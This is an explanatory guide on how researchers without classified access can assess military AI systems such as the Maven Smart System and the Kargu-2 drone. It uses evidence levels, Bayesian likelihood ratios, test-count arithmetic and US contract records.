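# How outside researchers can assess the safety of military AI systems without classified access

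## Military AI, what safety means for it, and what is kept secret

A military AI system is software that performs recognition, prediction, ranking or planning for an armed force, together with the people and equipment around it. Armed forces use such software for recruitment and equipment maintenance as well as for finding targets to bomb, and the problems differ by use. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that people debating military AI should name the particular system instead of saying "AI" wherever they can, because a criticism of one system often doesn't apply to another. Outside scrutiny has mostly gone to the systems closest to the use of force. These fall roughly into three kinds, though a single product can combine them.

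### Three kinds of system

A decision-support system gives people information or recommendations, such as a ranked target list, and leaves the formal decision to them. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System of the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025). It grew out of Project Maven, which the department founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first mainly to sort through drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employee protests, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes Project Maven, the wider programme that also produces target-recognition models, from the Maven Smart System, the platform on which users see and act on the results.

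The platform combines satellite and drone imagery, radar, intercepted signals, written documents and other feeds that used to be on separate machines. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which are trained to recognise objects in pictures, search the imagery and put a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. Analysts are responsible for confirming or correcting the label. On one screen, a user can then select a detected target, compare the aircraft or launchers that could hit it by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch its effects.

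*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. During the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports another official's figure of more than 100,000 users, twice the number in January. These figures measure speed and volume, but none gives the share of targets that the software and its users identified correctly.

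An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises US policy, which distinguishes autonomous weapons from human-supervised ones, whose operators can watch an attack and halt it, and from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. This classification depends on the operator's role and has little to do with how advanced the electronics are, so fairly old equipment can qualify as autonomous. Patriot and Aegis, air defence systems that the US military deployed in the 1980s, can engage incoming missiles automatically if their operators switch on that mode. An earlier Congressional Research Service briefing (2025) notes that some analysts also count Israel's Harpy, a radar-seeking drone from the same decade, and that its manufacturer describes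 it as fully autonomous.

In a more recent case, a small winged Russian drone on its way to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, hit a wall on 6 July 2026, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage and concluded that Russia lets AI choose the drone's final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian account of reporting by The New York Times. They found a small commercial Nvidia computer whose object-recognition code was unencrypted and still readable, according to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026). The conclusion is Ukraine's own interpretation of the debris, and Ukraine is a party to the war. Experts nonetheless believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop, according to Ruberry's *Fully autonomous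 Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026).

Armed forces also use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to search reports, answer questions in plain English and draft plans. The best-known example is Anthropic's model Claude, which later powered Maven's language functions after Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring the model onto classified networks. A former technology chief of the programme told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections, find patterns in them over time and help develop courses of action. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by category and rank them by strategic importance.

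Outsiders cannot easily tell how closely daily practice matches these descriptions. Much of the public material on the language model's functions comes from Palantir's own demonstrations, including one from 2023 that showed capabilities the company was still planning. The model may also have changed. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. CSIS could not establish which other company's model, if any, would become available in Maven.

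### Reliability and human control

Two separate questions make up the safety of such a system: whether it works reliably, and whether people control it.

Reliability is how often a system does its intended job under stated conditions of use. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that was trained on images of forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Engineers use the term "brittleness" for a rapid drop in performance when the input differs from the training data, sometimes in ways a person would think irrelevant. A figure such as "90% accurate" is therefore close to useless without details of the conditions, such as terrain, season and sensor.

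Human control is the real ability of people to understand, approve, refuse and stop what a system does. A formal approval step does not guarantee it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That may well be true of Maven, but it leaves open what those humans knew and how long they had. The 13,000 targets in Iran come to about 340 a day. At that rate, fifty officers working ten hours a day could have spent nearly an hour and a half on each target, while five would have had less than nine minutes. The published totals do not include the number of reviewers, so outsiders cannot tell from the tempo alone how long each review took, but the tempo is a fair reason to ask.

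A military AI system can meet its reliability requirement without being under effective human control. Suppose a system that recommends targets must identify military buildings correctly 95% of the time, and does so in trials. If an officer approves all 200 recommendations received in a shift without opening the imagery, about ten of the buildings will be the wrong ones. The software will have met its specification, but nobody will have known to stop those ten strikes. A much less accurate system might lead to fewer wrong strikes if an officer checked every building against recent photographs.

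The two questions also differ in importance from system to system. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, points out that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead straight to a lethal attack, whereas one by a decision-support system causes harm only if people act on it. The person using a decision-support system is therefore the last safeguard, but the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy, 3000.09, applies to weapons and leaves these systems out. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, attributes this omission to a flawed presumption that humans remain in control of such systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

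The main reason to doubt the safeguard is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Psychologists distinguish errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert, from errors of commission, in which someone acts on the machine's wrong advice. Better software can increase these errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a research review in which people made more of them with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An officer who has just seen 199 correct recommendations might plausibly accept the next one without enough checking.

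Few experiments use military personnel as subjects. Kahn and colleagues ran one with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was correct or incorrect at random. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for a group of 702 young people with some university education from nine countries. These percentages are of all trials, whether the advice was right or wrong. For trials with wrong advice alone, the paper's statistical model gives rates of about 8% and 18%.

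The difference is consistent with training helping, but the experiment could not prove that training caused it. The experiment has limited relevance to a wartime headquarters because each cadet saw only ten aircraft and the advice was wrong about as often as it was right. No cadet therefore had the long run of good recommendations under which earlier research found the bias to be strongest. The design also could not detect errors of omission.

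Participants in both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, though Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some may have felt sure of their first answer. Distrust of a machine can also cause deaths, as it did in 1988, when the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

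### What is secret, what is public, and who is looking

Armed forces normally keep secret their test data, error rates, rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may open fire), operating logs and model versions. With these records, researchers could directly answer most questions about reliability and control. The logs matter most after a bad strike, because they can show what appeared on the screen, who approved the strike and how many seconds later. Without the model version, researchers cannot tell whether a published test result describes software that the unit still runs.

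A surprising amount of information about military AI is public. Governments publish contracts, budget books, policy directives and some audits, and they cannot hide craters or drone wreckage in another country. Anyone can learn that the ceiling of Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, or that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network. The Department of War has publicly described an exercise in which a rocket artillery unit received targeting data through Maven while practising loading its launcher onto a transport aircraft.

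Some unpublished information also reaches the public. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo that made Maven a program of record, a formally approved programme with stable funding, and DefenseScoop (2026), a trade publication, obtained a copy. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documentation for its explainer. However, material that reaches the public through officials and suppliers tends to present the system favourably, and readers can easily adopt its conclusions along with its facts. The CSIS explainer, for instance, says Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" but gives no error rate to support this.

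The outsiders who work with this material are academics, journalists, think-tank analysts, lawyers and campaigners without security clearance. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, is typical. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of early military AI in Somalia that Airwars published in November 2026, found no evidence that the technology had reduced civilian harm. Some outsiders have more access than others. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco had more direct access to Maven than to any comparable system, but they still describe their knowledge of systems now in use as limited, partly by classification. Wood and colleagues admit that they are making educated guesses about the most secret systems.

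Unlike outside researchers, auditors, inspectors general and legislators see classified material, and they publish part of what they learn. In the United States, the auditors belong to the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, while inspectors general work inside the departments they oversee. The defence committees of Congress are due to receive a report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, as well as notice of any waiver under directive 3000.09. Outside researchers have no such rights and depend on the parts of official inquiries that can be made public, but they choose their own questions and can publish everything they find.

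There are good reasons for much of the secrecy. Marijan (2025) explains in *Through a Glass, Darkly* that detailed knowledge of how a system works could help an adversary poison its data or interfere with its operation, and could give away a technical lead. An army that knew which camouflage defeats a recognition model would use it, so the model's error rates are sensitive in a way that a medical scanner's are not. Marijan expects armed forces to accept "internal transparency", which lets their own operators understand a system, much more readily than outside evaluation.

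Because of this secrecy, outsiders often cannot establish whether AI had a part in an attack, let alone whether it worked. In May 2026, Klare still called its role in the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, unclear. Sometimes outsiders find out only years later. In October 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, three men were driving home from work at an olive press a few hundred metres away. Maven detected their vehicle, which American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, according to Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Two of the men died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. He told his story to the American broadcaster NPR later that year, when few people knew that Maven was in use there. The US military rejected his claim. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon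 opened a second review but has never released the results.

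## Turning "is it safe?" into claims that evidence can test

An assessment begins by breaking the broad question of safety into claims that evidence can support or contradict. Barakat and NPR could not have answered "Was Maven safe?" in 2019, but they could have asked whether the headquarters behind the raid had the software, whether the software had picked out Barakat's vehicle, and what the ground commander knew before calling in the attack. A document, a log or a witness could provide the answer to each of these questions.

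Engineers formalize this step in an assurance case, which sets out why people should have confidence in a system. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes its three elements: claims about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence from observing it, and an argument for why evidence gathered in one setting supports a claim about another. The argument is easy to leave out. For example, a news story may cite a genuine contract as evidence that a targeting system works, but armies also buy systems that don't work, so the story still needs an argument connecting the contract to the system's performance.

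### Six levels of claim

Most claims about a military AI system stand on one of six levels, and each level calls for its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The system exists | A demonstration before outside witnesses, technical documents, a recovered specimen | The supplier's admission that the function is still planned, a hidden operator behind the demonstration |
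| An armed force bought it | A signed contract, a payment, a delivery record | A cancelled award, a framework contract with no orders |
| A unit fielded it | Photographs of it with troops, training records, users' accounts | An audit or budget document of the same date that lists it as unfinished |
| Someone used it in this event | A log, fragments at a located site, an operator's account of the strike | Fragments of a different weapon, a delivery date after the event |
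| It performs at a given rate | Counted successes and failures under stated conditions | More failures than the claimed rate allows, in comparable conditions |
| People control it | Records of what operators saw, how long they had, and what they refused or stopped | Approvals within seconds, no means of aborting, no refusals despite known errors |

Evidence for one level rarely supports claims about the next. The billion-dollar ceiling of Palantir's contract shows that the Pentagon bought Maven, and the 100,000 users show that units fielded it, but neither figure shows how often Maven mistakes a school for a barracks. A later level also doesn't always imply the earlier ones. An ally can donate a weapon, so a unit may field something its government never bought, and a wreck at a strike site can show that a weapon exists and was used without showing whether it was bought.

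A claim also has to specify which function it is about. "This drone is autonomous" could mean that it flies to an area by itself, follows a target an operator has chosen, or chooses the target itself. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) uses a scale with five degrees of human control. At the highest, people deliberate about each target before an attack, often by looking at it. At the next three, in descending order, they choose from a list the system has generated, approve a target it proposes, or have only a limited time to veto its choice. At the lowest, the system attacks whatever fits a profile programmed in advance. Operators can often switch modes, so the degree of control over the same weapon can change from day to day. Bode and Watts focused on where, when and under what supervision armies use such weapons, partly because open sources revealed too little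 about technical capabilities and rules of engagement.

### Weighing a piece of evidence

Suppose investigators find a burnt-out truck beside the wreck of a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then crashes into a target. They want to know whether the drone chose the truck by itself. Before looking for more evidence, they should write down the competing explanations. The drone may have chosen the truck. An operator may have chosen it over a video link, or chosen it and then lost the link while the drone kept following the truck. Or a shell may have hit the truck before the drone came down. Good evidence would be much more likely under one of these explanations than under the others.

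The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of finding the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless for that claim. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives the effect:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Say the investigators start with a 30% probability that the weapon attacked autonomously. The odds are 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.43. They then find a sales brochure that advertises autonomous attack. Manufacturers like to advertise autonomy whether or not an army uses it, so the investigators put the probability of such a brochure at 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of those two probabilities, 1.125, raises them to 0.48, which is a probability of about 33%.

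Suppose that, instead of the brochure, they recover a log from the drone's memory that records an attack with no operator input. They put the probability of recovering such a log at 0.6 if the attack was autonomous, since a crash often destroys the memory, and at 0.02 if it was not, to allow for a forgery or a misreading. The first probability is 30 times the second, so the odds that the attack was autonomous rise to 12.9 and the probability to about 93%. In whole numbers, 300 of 1,000 such strikes would be autonomous, and 180 of those would yield a log. Of the other 700, 14 would yield a false one, so 180 of the 194 logs would be right.

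These inputs are judgements, so investigators should try other values to see whether the conclusion changes. Someone who started at 10% would reach only 11% with the brochure and 77% with the log. The result depends even more on the log's authenticity. If the chance of a false log were 0.2 instead of 0.02, the ratio would fall to 3, and the log would raise the investigators' estimate from 30% to only 56%.

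Analysts can multiply the ratios of several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent, meaning that their information comes from different origins. Two unconnected witnesses, each with a ratio of 3, would raise a probability of 30% to 79%. If five newspapers all quoted the same one of those witnesses, the probability would rise only to 56%, but a reader who counted them as five separate witnesses would get 99%.

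An arms embargo investigation shows how independent sources can build up a case. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the embargo for the Security Council, suspected the cargo ship Bana of carrying weapons from Turkey in January 2020. The ship had declared a Tunisian port as its destination, but its tracking transponder stopped transmitting for more than two and a half days and resumed as the ship was sailing away from Libya. A fuel receipt placed it in Tripoli on 29 January. Three crew members told the Italian authorities about a cargo of tanks and rocket launchers, and photographs taken on board show a howitzer and an anti-aircraft gun. The transponder data, the receipt and the crew's evidence reached the panel by separate routes. The testimony and the photographs both came from the crew, so they count for somewhat less than two independent sources would.

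### When the record is silent

The effect of missing evidence can be calculated the same way. In the invented example, a search of the wreck would fail to produce a log in 40% of autonomous attacks and 98% of the others. The ratio is about 0.4, so an unsuccessful search lowers the probability that the attack was autonomous from 30% to 15%. This applies only if somebody searched the wreck. If soldiers hauled it away before anyone could open it, the absence of a log is equally likely whether or not the attack was autonomous, and the investigators should stay at 30%.

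The absence of a record or reply is informative when one would normally be expected. Merchant ships normally broadcast their position, so the UN panel treated a ship's failure to transmit as a warning sign, though it required several signs before it classed a ship as suspect. The panel also gave the United Arab Emirates' failure to answer its letters as one of four reasons for suspecting certain military cargo flights. That is weaker evidence, because governments leave letters unanswered for many reasons.

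Secrecy is normal in military AI, so the absence of a published test is weak evidence that no test took place. Richard and colleagues studied the testing of agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own sources and tools. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They concluded that established methods rest on eight assumptions that agentic systems weaken, for example that the system behaves the same way when a test is repeated. But they warn that classified programmes may already fill the gaps, and that public documents over-represent formal frameworks compared with what testers do from experience. Their findings concern "the documented record", and they inferred the weaknesses by reasoning about the methods, without running experiments.

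A researcher can accurately cite the paper for the claim that published methods do not support broad assurances about agentic command systems, but not for the claim that the Pentagon cannot test them. In June 2026, the Department of War launched Agent Network, a project to have AI agents scan intelligence and offer commanders options, and promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". If no results appear, critics who record where and when they looked can fairly write that the public has no evidence that the department kept its promise, but not that the department broke it.

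### Preserving the evidence

Because so much depends on whether a log or photograph is authentic, investigators must be able to show where it came from and that nobody has altered it. The usual standard is the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, which the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN human rights office published in 2020. They wrote it so that courts and human rights inquiries could rely on material from the internet, but it suits investigations of military AI just as well.

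Under the protocol, an investigator who finds a relevant page saves its address, its source code, a full capture and any images or video with their metadata, and notes who collected it, when and how. The investigator also computes a hash, a short string derived from the file that changes if anyone alters even one character. The investigator then keeps one copy untouched, analyzes another, and records everyone who handles the material. Verifying the source, the file's technical properties and its content is a separate step, because a matching hash proves only that the file has not changed since it was collected, and a staged video would also pass that check.

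Dated captures of suppliers' web pages are worth saving because companies revise those pages. When Bode and Watts described how the Turkish company STM had "previously advertised" the machine learning in one of its drones, they cited two news articles for the wording. A dated capture of STM's own page would have been stronger evidence.

### How many trials a reliability claim needs

Claims about performance need counting as well as authentication. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent of one another. The probability of n trials without a single failure is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, testers need enough clean trials that such a run would be a fluke, with a probability of at most 5%:

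(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 5%, this gives 58.4, so testers need 59 trials without a failure. For 1% they need 299, and for 0.1% nearly 3,000. Dividing 3 by p gives approximately the same numbers. One failure raises the requirement for the 5% bound from 59 trials to 93. The 95% means that the procedure would pass a system worse than the limit less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular system is good enough, which also depends on what people knew about the system before the test.

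The formula is useful for judging suppliers' claims. A company that reports twenty perfect demonstrations has ruled out only failure rates above about 14%, even if it left out no failed ones. Even a 1% failure rate may be too high. At the pace of the Iran war, about 340 targets a day, it would mean three or four failures daily.

All this assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose a recognition system fails on 1% of images in clear weather and 20% in blowing dust. If nine in ten trials take place in clear weather, its failure rate in testing will be 2.9%. For a unit that fights in dust half the time, the failure rate will be 10.5%, and more trials with the same mix won't reveal the difference. Fifty-nine passes over the same parked truck on the same afternoon are also much closer to one trial than to 59.

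Richard and colleagues break the assumption into parts that an outsider can check one by one: whether the testers used the version that troops have, in the conditions troops face, on a fair sample of cases, and with a measure that matters in operations. Agentic systems make the first part difficult to check. An agent that keeps a memory between sessions is a different system a week later, even if nobody has updated it. Its mistakes also accumulate, because the output of one step becomes the input of the next. Even if the steps failed independently, an agent that got each one right 99% of the time would complete a ten-step task without error only about 90% of the time.

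### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The drone advertised by STM, a state-owned company, was the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and dives into its target. In 2021 it became famous as possibly the first machine to have killed people autonomously. The story began with a few sentences in the same UN report that documented the voyage of the Bana.

Paragraph 63 of the report describes an offensive that Libya's Government of National Accord, with Turkish support, launched on 27 March 2020 against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east. The panel writes that Haftar's convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the ...", such as the Kargu-2, and "other loitering munitions". It says the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator,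 which it calls "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

The first of these sentences does not separate attacks by remotely piloted aircraft from attacks by autonomous weapons, so it does not establish that a Kargu-2 hit anything. The second describes how the weapons were set up, and leaves open whether any of them attacked without a link to an operator. Even if one did, the attack could still have involved a human choice. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, raises the possibility that the drones merely locked onto targets and tracked them by camera, much as heat-seeking missiles follow a hot engine. The word "find" suggests more than that, but it is the panel's interpretation, and the panel gives no technical detail to support it.

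The paragraph also doesn't describe an event in the sense that the fourth claim level requires. Journalists commonly dated the attack to March 2020, but the panel dates only the start of the offensive and says the attack happened "subsequently". According to the report's summary, Haftar's forces didn't leave the outskirts of Tripoli until early June. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case for the Red Cross, includes excerpts from the report and an analysis by James Vincent of The Verge. Vincent took the panel to mean that Haftar's troops "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. This looks like a misreading, because the sentence follows a reference to Pantsir S-1 air defence systems and goes on to mention their use "in a passive electro-optical role", which describes equipment rather than troops. Neither paragraph reports a death caused by a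 Kargu-2.

The panel had better grounds for placing the weapon in Libya than for describing its programming. Its table of embargo violations lists a transfer of Kargu-2 munitions, which the panel identified on 27 May 2020 and attributed to Turkey. The sentence on programming has no footnote of its own. A note on an earlier page, which seems to cover the account of the fighting in general, lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two think-tank publications, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary. Readers cannot tell which of these, if any, supports the claim about connectivity. The wording might come from STM's marketing. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021) uses almost the same phrase about attacking without data connectivity when it summarizes STM's product description. The news site may have borrowed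 the phrase from the panel, or both may have taken it from the company. If both took it from the company, the panel's sentence would be evidence that the feature was advertised, but not that it was used.

The press took up the story in late May 2021, after Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University who studies drones, wrote about the paragraph in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He said that if "anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the first known case involving AI. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) kept some of this caution. NPR's story, published by WRVO as *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021), cited the UN in its headline for the news that such a drone had been used in combat, but noted in the text that the panel had not explicitly reported any deaths. Business Insider's headline, which EurAsian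 Times reproduced, was "A rogue killer drone 'hunted down' a human target without being instructed to". That headline added the single victim and the disobedience, whereas in the panel's account someone had programmed the weapons to attack.

Even Kallenborn's own university made a stronger claim than he did. George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) opens by saying that a drone "autonomously attacked soldiers", but then quotes him: "We don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people". By June the story had appeared in dozens of places, but nearly all of them relied on the same paragraph and so should count as one source of evidence.

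Kallenborn told The Verge that the report "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald, who lectures on war studies at King's College London, agreed that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". He also noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were in use at the same time, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. Kallenborn himself gave the best reason for doubt: "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." If a soldier saw one dive at his convoy, his testimony would be good evidence that the weapon was used, but it would have a likelihood ratio of about 1 on whether the weapon was operating autonomously.

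The Turkish side denied autonomous attacks but gave conflicting details. According to EurAsian Times, STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator presses a button and can call off the attack until the last moment. He said the drones used autonomy to navigate and to tell humans, animals and vehicles apart. Turkish military sources similarly told Al-Monitor that the drones flew themselves to the target area and operators then decided whether to strike. But TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes İsmail Demir, then Turkey's head of defence procurement, as saying that humans control even navigation to the target. Demir conceded that Turkey could field the autonomous capability if it wished. Like the brochure in the invented example, these denials deserve little weight, because a company and a government accused of this would probably deny it whether or not it was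 true.

Nobody disputes the lowest-level claim, that the Kargu-2 exists. Whether the 2020 version could choose its own targets is less certain, because the evidence consists of advertising, Demir's concession and Güleryüz's remark that "we are not there yet". STM has since promoted a radio-homing Kargu as fully autonomous, and footage released by STM (2025) shows six Kargus making a coordinated attack on designated targets. This newer marketing doesn't establish what the 2020 version could do, because it shows later versions and the software may have changed a great deal in five years.

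Purchases of the drone are well documented in general, but unclear in Libya. According to STM, the drone entered the Turkish inventory in 2018, and Güleryüz reported sales to more than ten countries in 2024 (Yeni Şafak, *Turkish defense firm STM's drone sold to over 10 countries in 2024*, 2025). These sources don't show who paid for the drones in Libya or whether Turkish personnel kept possession of them.

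The strongest claim is that the Kargu-2 was used in the fighting in Libya. The panel found that it was, and military sources told Al-Monitor that the drone had been used in combat there several times. Those sources were in effect admitting to a breach of the UN arms embargo, and people rarely invent admissions that damage their own side. But no public source links a Kargu-2 to a particular strike with a date, a place and a victim.

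The evidence for an autonomous attack is essentially the panel's one sentence. A reader who initially thinks such an attack 30% likely, and thinks the panel twice as likely to have written the sentence if the attack took place as if it didn't, should raise that estimate to about 46%. Others may choose different numbers. Starting from 30%, reaching the near-certainty of some headlines would require thinking the sentence more than 40 times as likely if the attack took place, which is hard to justify for one sentence without a stated source.

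The panel gives no number of launches, hits or wrong targets, so the drones' performance cannot be measured from its account. UNIDIR expected the drones to fail "constantly" in such a complex environment, but it inferred this from the general brittleness of such systems, not from data from Libya. It is also unclear how much control people had over the drones. The Turkish account puts the Kargu-2 near the top of Bode and Watts's scale, where a person decides on each target, while the panel's wording suggests the bottom. A mission file, a log or an operator's testimony could show which is right. UNIDIR warns that even examining a weapon's insides does not always show what it can do, so a captured drone might not settle the question.

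## Tracing contracts, suppliers and their claims

Nobody has established who paid for the Kargu-2 drones in Libya. But in countries that publish their purchases, whether an armed force bought a system is often the easiest question to answer, and it requires no fieldwork. Contracts can also show what the buyer wanted the system to do and whether the buyer asked for any tests.

### From a name to a contract

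Researchers can start a contract search with the name of a system, company or office, but one name is rarely enough. For example, the Pentagon's main contract for the Maven Smart System went to Palantir USG Inc., a subsidiary of Palantir. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office funded the contract, but an Army contracting office in Maryland awarded it, so someone who searched only for awards by the AI office could miss it.

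SAM.gov, the US government's procurement site, publishes solicitations, in which an agency describes what it wants and invites bids. These often include a draft statement of work, which makes them more informative than the award itself. The Pentagon also announces large awards each working day; for years the threshold was $7.5 million. The Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS) collects individual contract actions, and since October 2025 its reporting threshold has been $15,000 in most cases. USAspending combines this data with reports on subcontracts. The government has been moving FPDS's public search into SAM.gov, so instructions in older guides may no longer work.

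Pentagon contract entries normally reach the public databases only after 90 days, so if a recent award is missing, that is very weak evidence that it doesn't exist. The daily announcements are much faster. The Pentagon awarded a large addition to the Maven contract on 20 May 2025 and announced it the next day. Subcontract records have bigger gaps. The main contractor files them and has to report only direct subcontracts worth more than a few tens of thousands of dollars, so companies further down the chain don't appear.

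The contract number links these records. The Maven contract's number is W911QX-24-D-0012. The first six characters identify the contracting office, 24 is the fiscal year, and D means the agency places orders under the contract over time. A 9 in place of the D marks an other transaction agreement, a contract form often used for prototypes and exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. Announcements print the hyphens but most databases omit them, so a thorough search uses both versions.

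A contract's number can also reveal its history. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice study, lists an agreement under which the arms company Anduril develops an augmented-reality headset for the Army. The study dates the agreement to April 2025, but the 21 in its number fits an earlier date, because the Army signed the deal with Microsoft in 2021 and later transferred it to Anduril. Companies also have identifiers, which stay the same however a clerk spells the company's name. Palantir USG's, for example, is HNN4F9JZWDY8. A parent company and its subsidiaries may each have their own.

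### The Maven trail

A search of the Pentagon's main contracts in 2017 would not have turned up Google's part in Project Maven, because Google worked as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a technology contractor in Virginia. The public learned of Google's role in March 2018, when journalists obtained information from inside the company.

Palantir's role is much easier to trace. According to HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes US award data, its Maven contract followed a prototype made under an other transaction agreement. The contract began on 28 May 2024, runs for five years and had an initial ceiling of $480 million. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the contract would extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations. In May 2025, the Pentagon raised the ceiling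 by $795 million to $1.275 billion, widely reported as $1.3 billion. According to DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025), Pentagon leaders wanted to prepare for a large increase in demand.

Many readers will have taken this for money spent. The headline of Maher (2025), in *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B*, invites that reading. Toh and Ayoub also write that the Pentagon plans to raise its spending on the system to nearly $1.3 billion, although their own appendix shows that it had committed only $293 million. The contract record contains several different amounts:

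| Amount | Meaning | Maven contract, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The most that the Pentagon may order under the contract | $1,275 million |
| Orders | The value of the orders placed so far | $328.9 million |
| Obligation | Funds that the Pentagon has legally committed | $292.7 million |
| Money spent | Payments that the supplier has received | Not in the record |

The Pentagon had thus committed 23% of the ceiling, and it has no duty to use the rest. The written summary on HigherGov's page wrongly gives the value of the orders as the obligation. It also describes the award as both "full & open" and sole source, though the detailed fields show that Palantir was the only bidder. The page, last modified in September 2025, lists Dianne Feinstein as one of the company's senators, almost two years after her death. Researchers can use sites like this to find a record, but they should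 check the details against the official entry.

The contract also doesn't cover all the Pentagon's spending on Maven. Toh and Ayoub list a second contract, from September 2024, which gives the armed services access to the system and has a ceiling of $100 million. In July 2025 the Army combined 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement that includes Maven licences and has a ceiling of $10 billion. The three ceilings add up to $11.4 billion, but the obligations come to about $435 million, and some of the Army's share may have paid for other software.

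In August 2026 the trade press reported a memo on further purchases from Palantir. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, writes that it orders agencies to find uses for the company's software but doesn't mention the justifications required for work without competition. Jamison (2026), in *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027*, attributes the instruction to Deputy Secretary Feinberg. The memo is good evidence of what the Pentagon intends to buy, but researchers would need the later contract actions to confirm a purchase. They can also look for the written justifications, many of which agencies publish, because these may explain why no other product would do.

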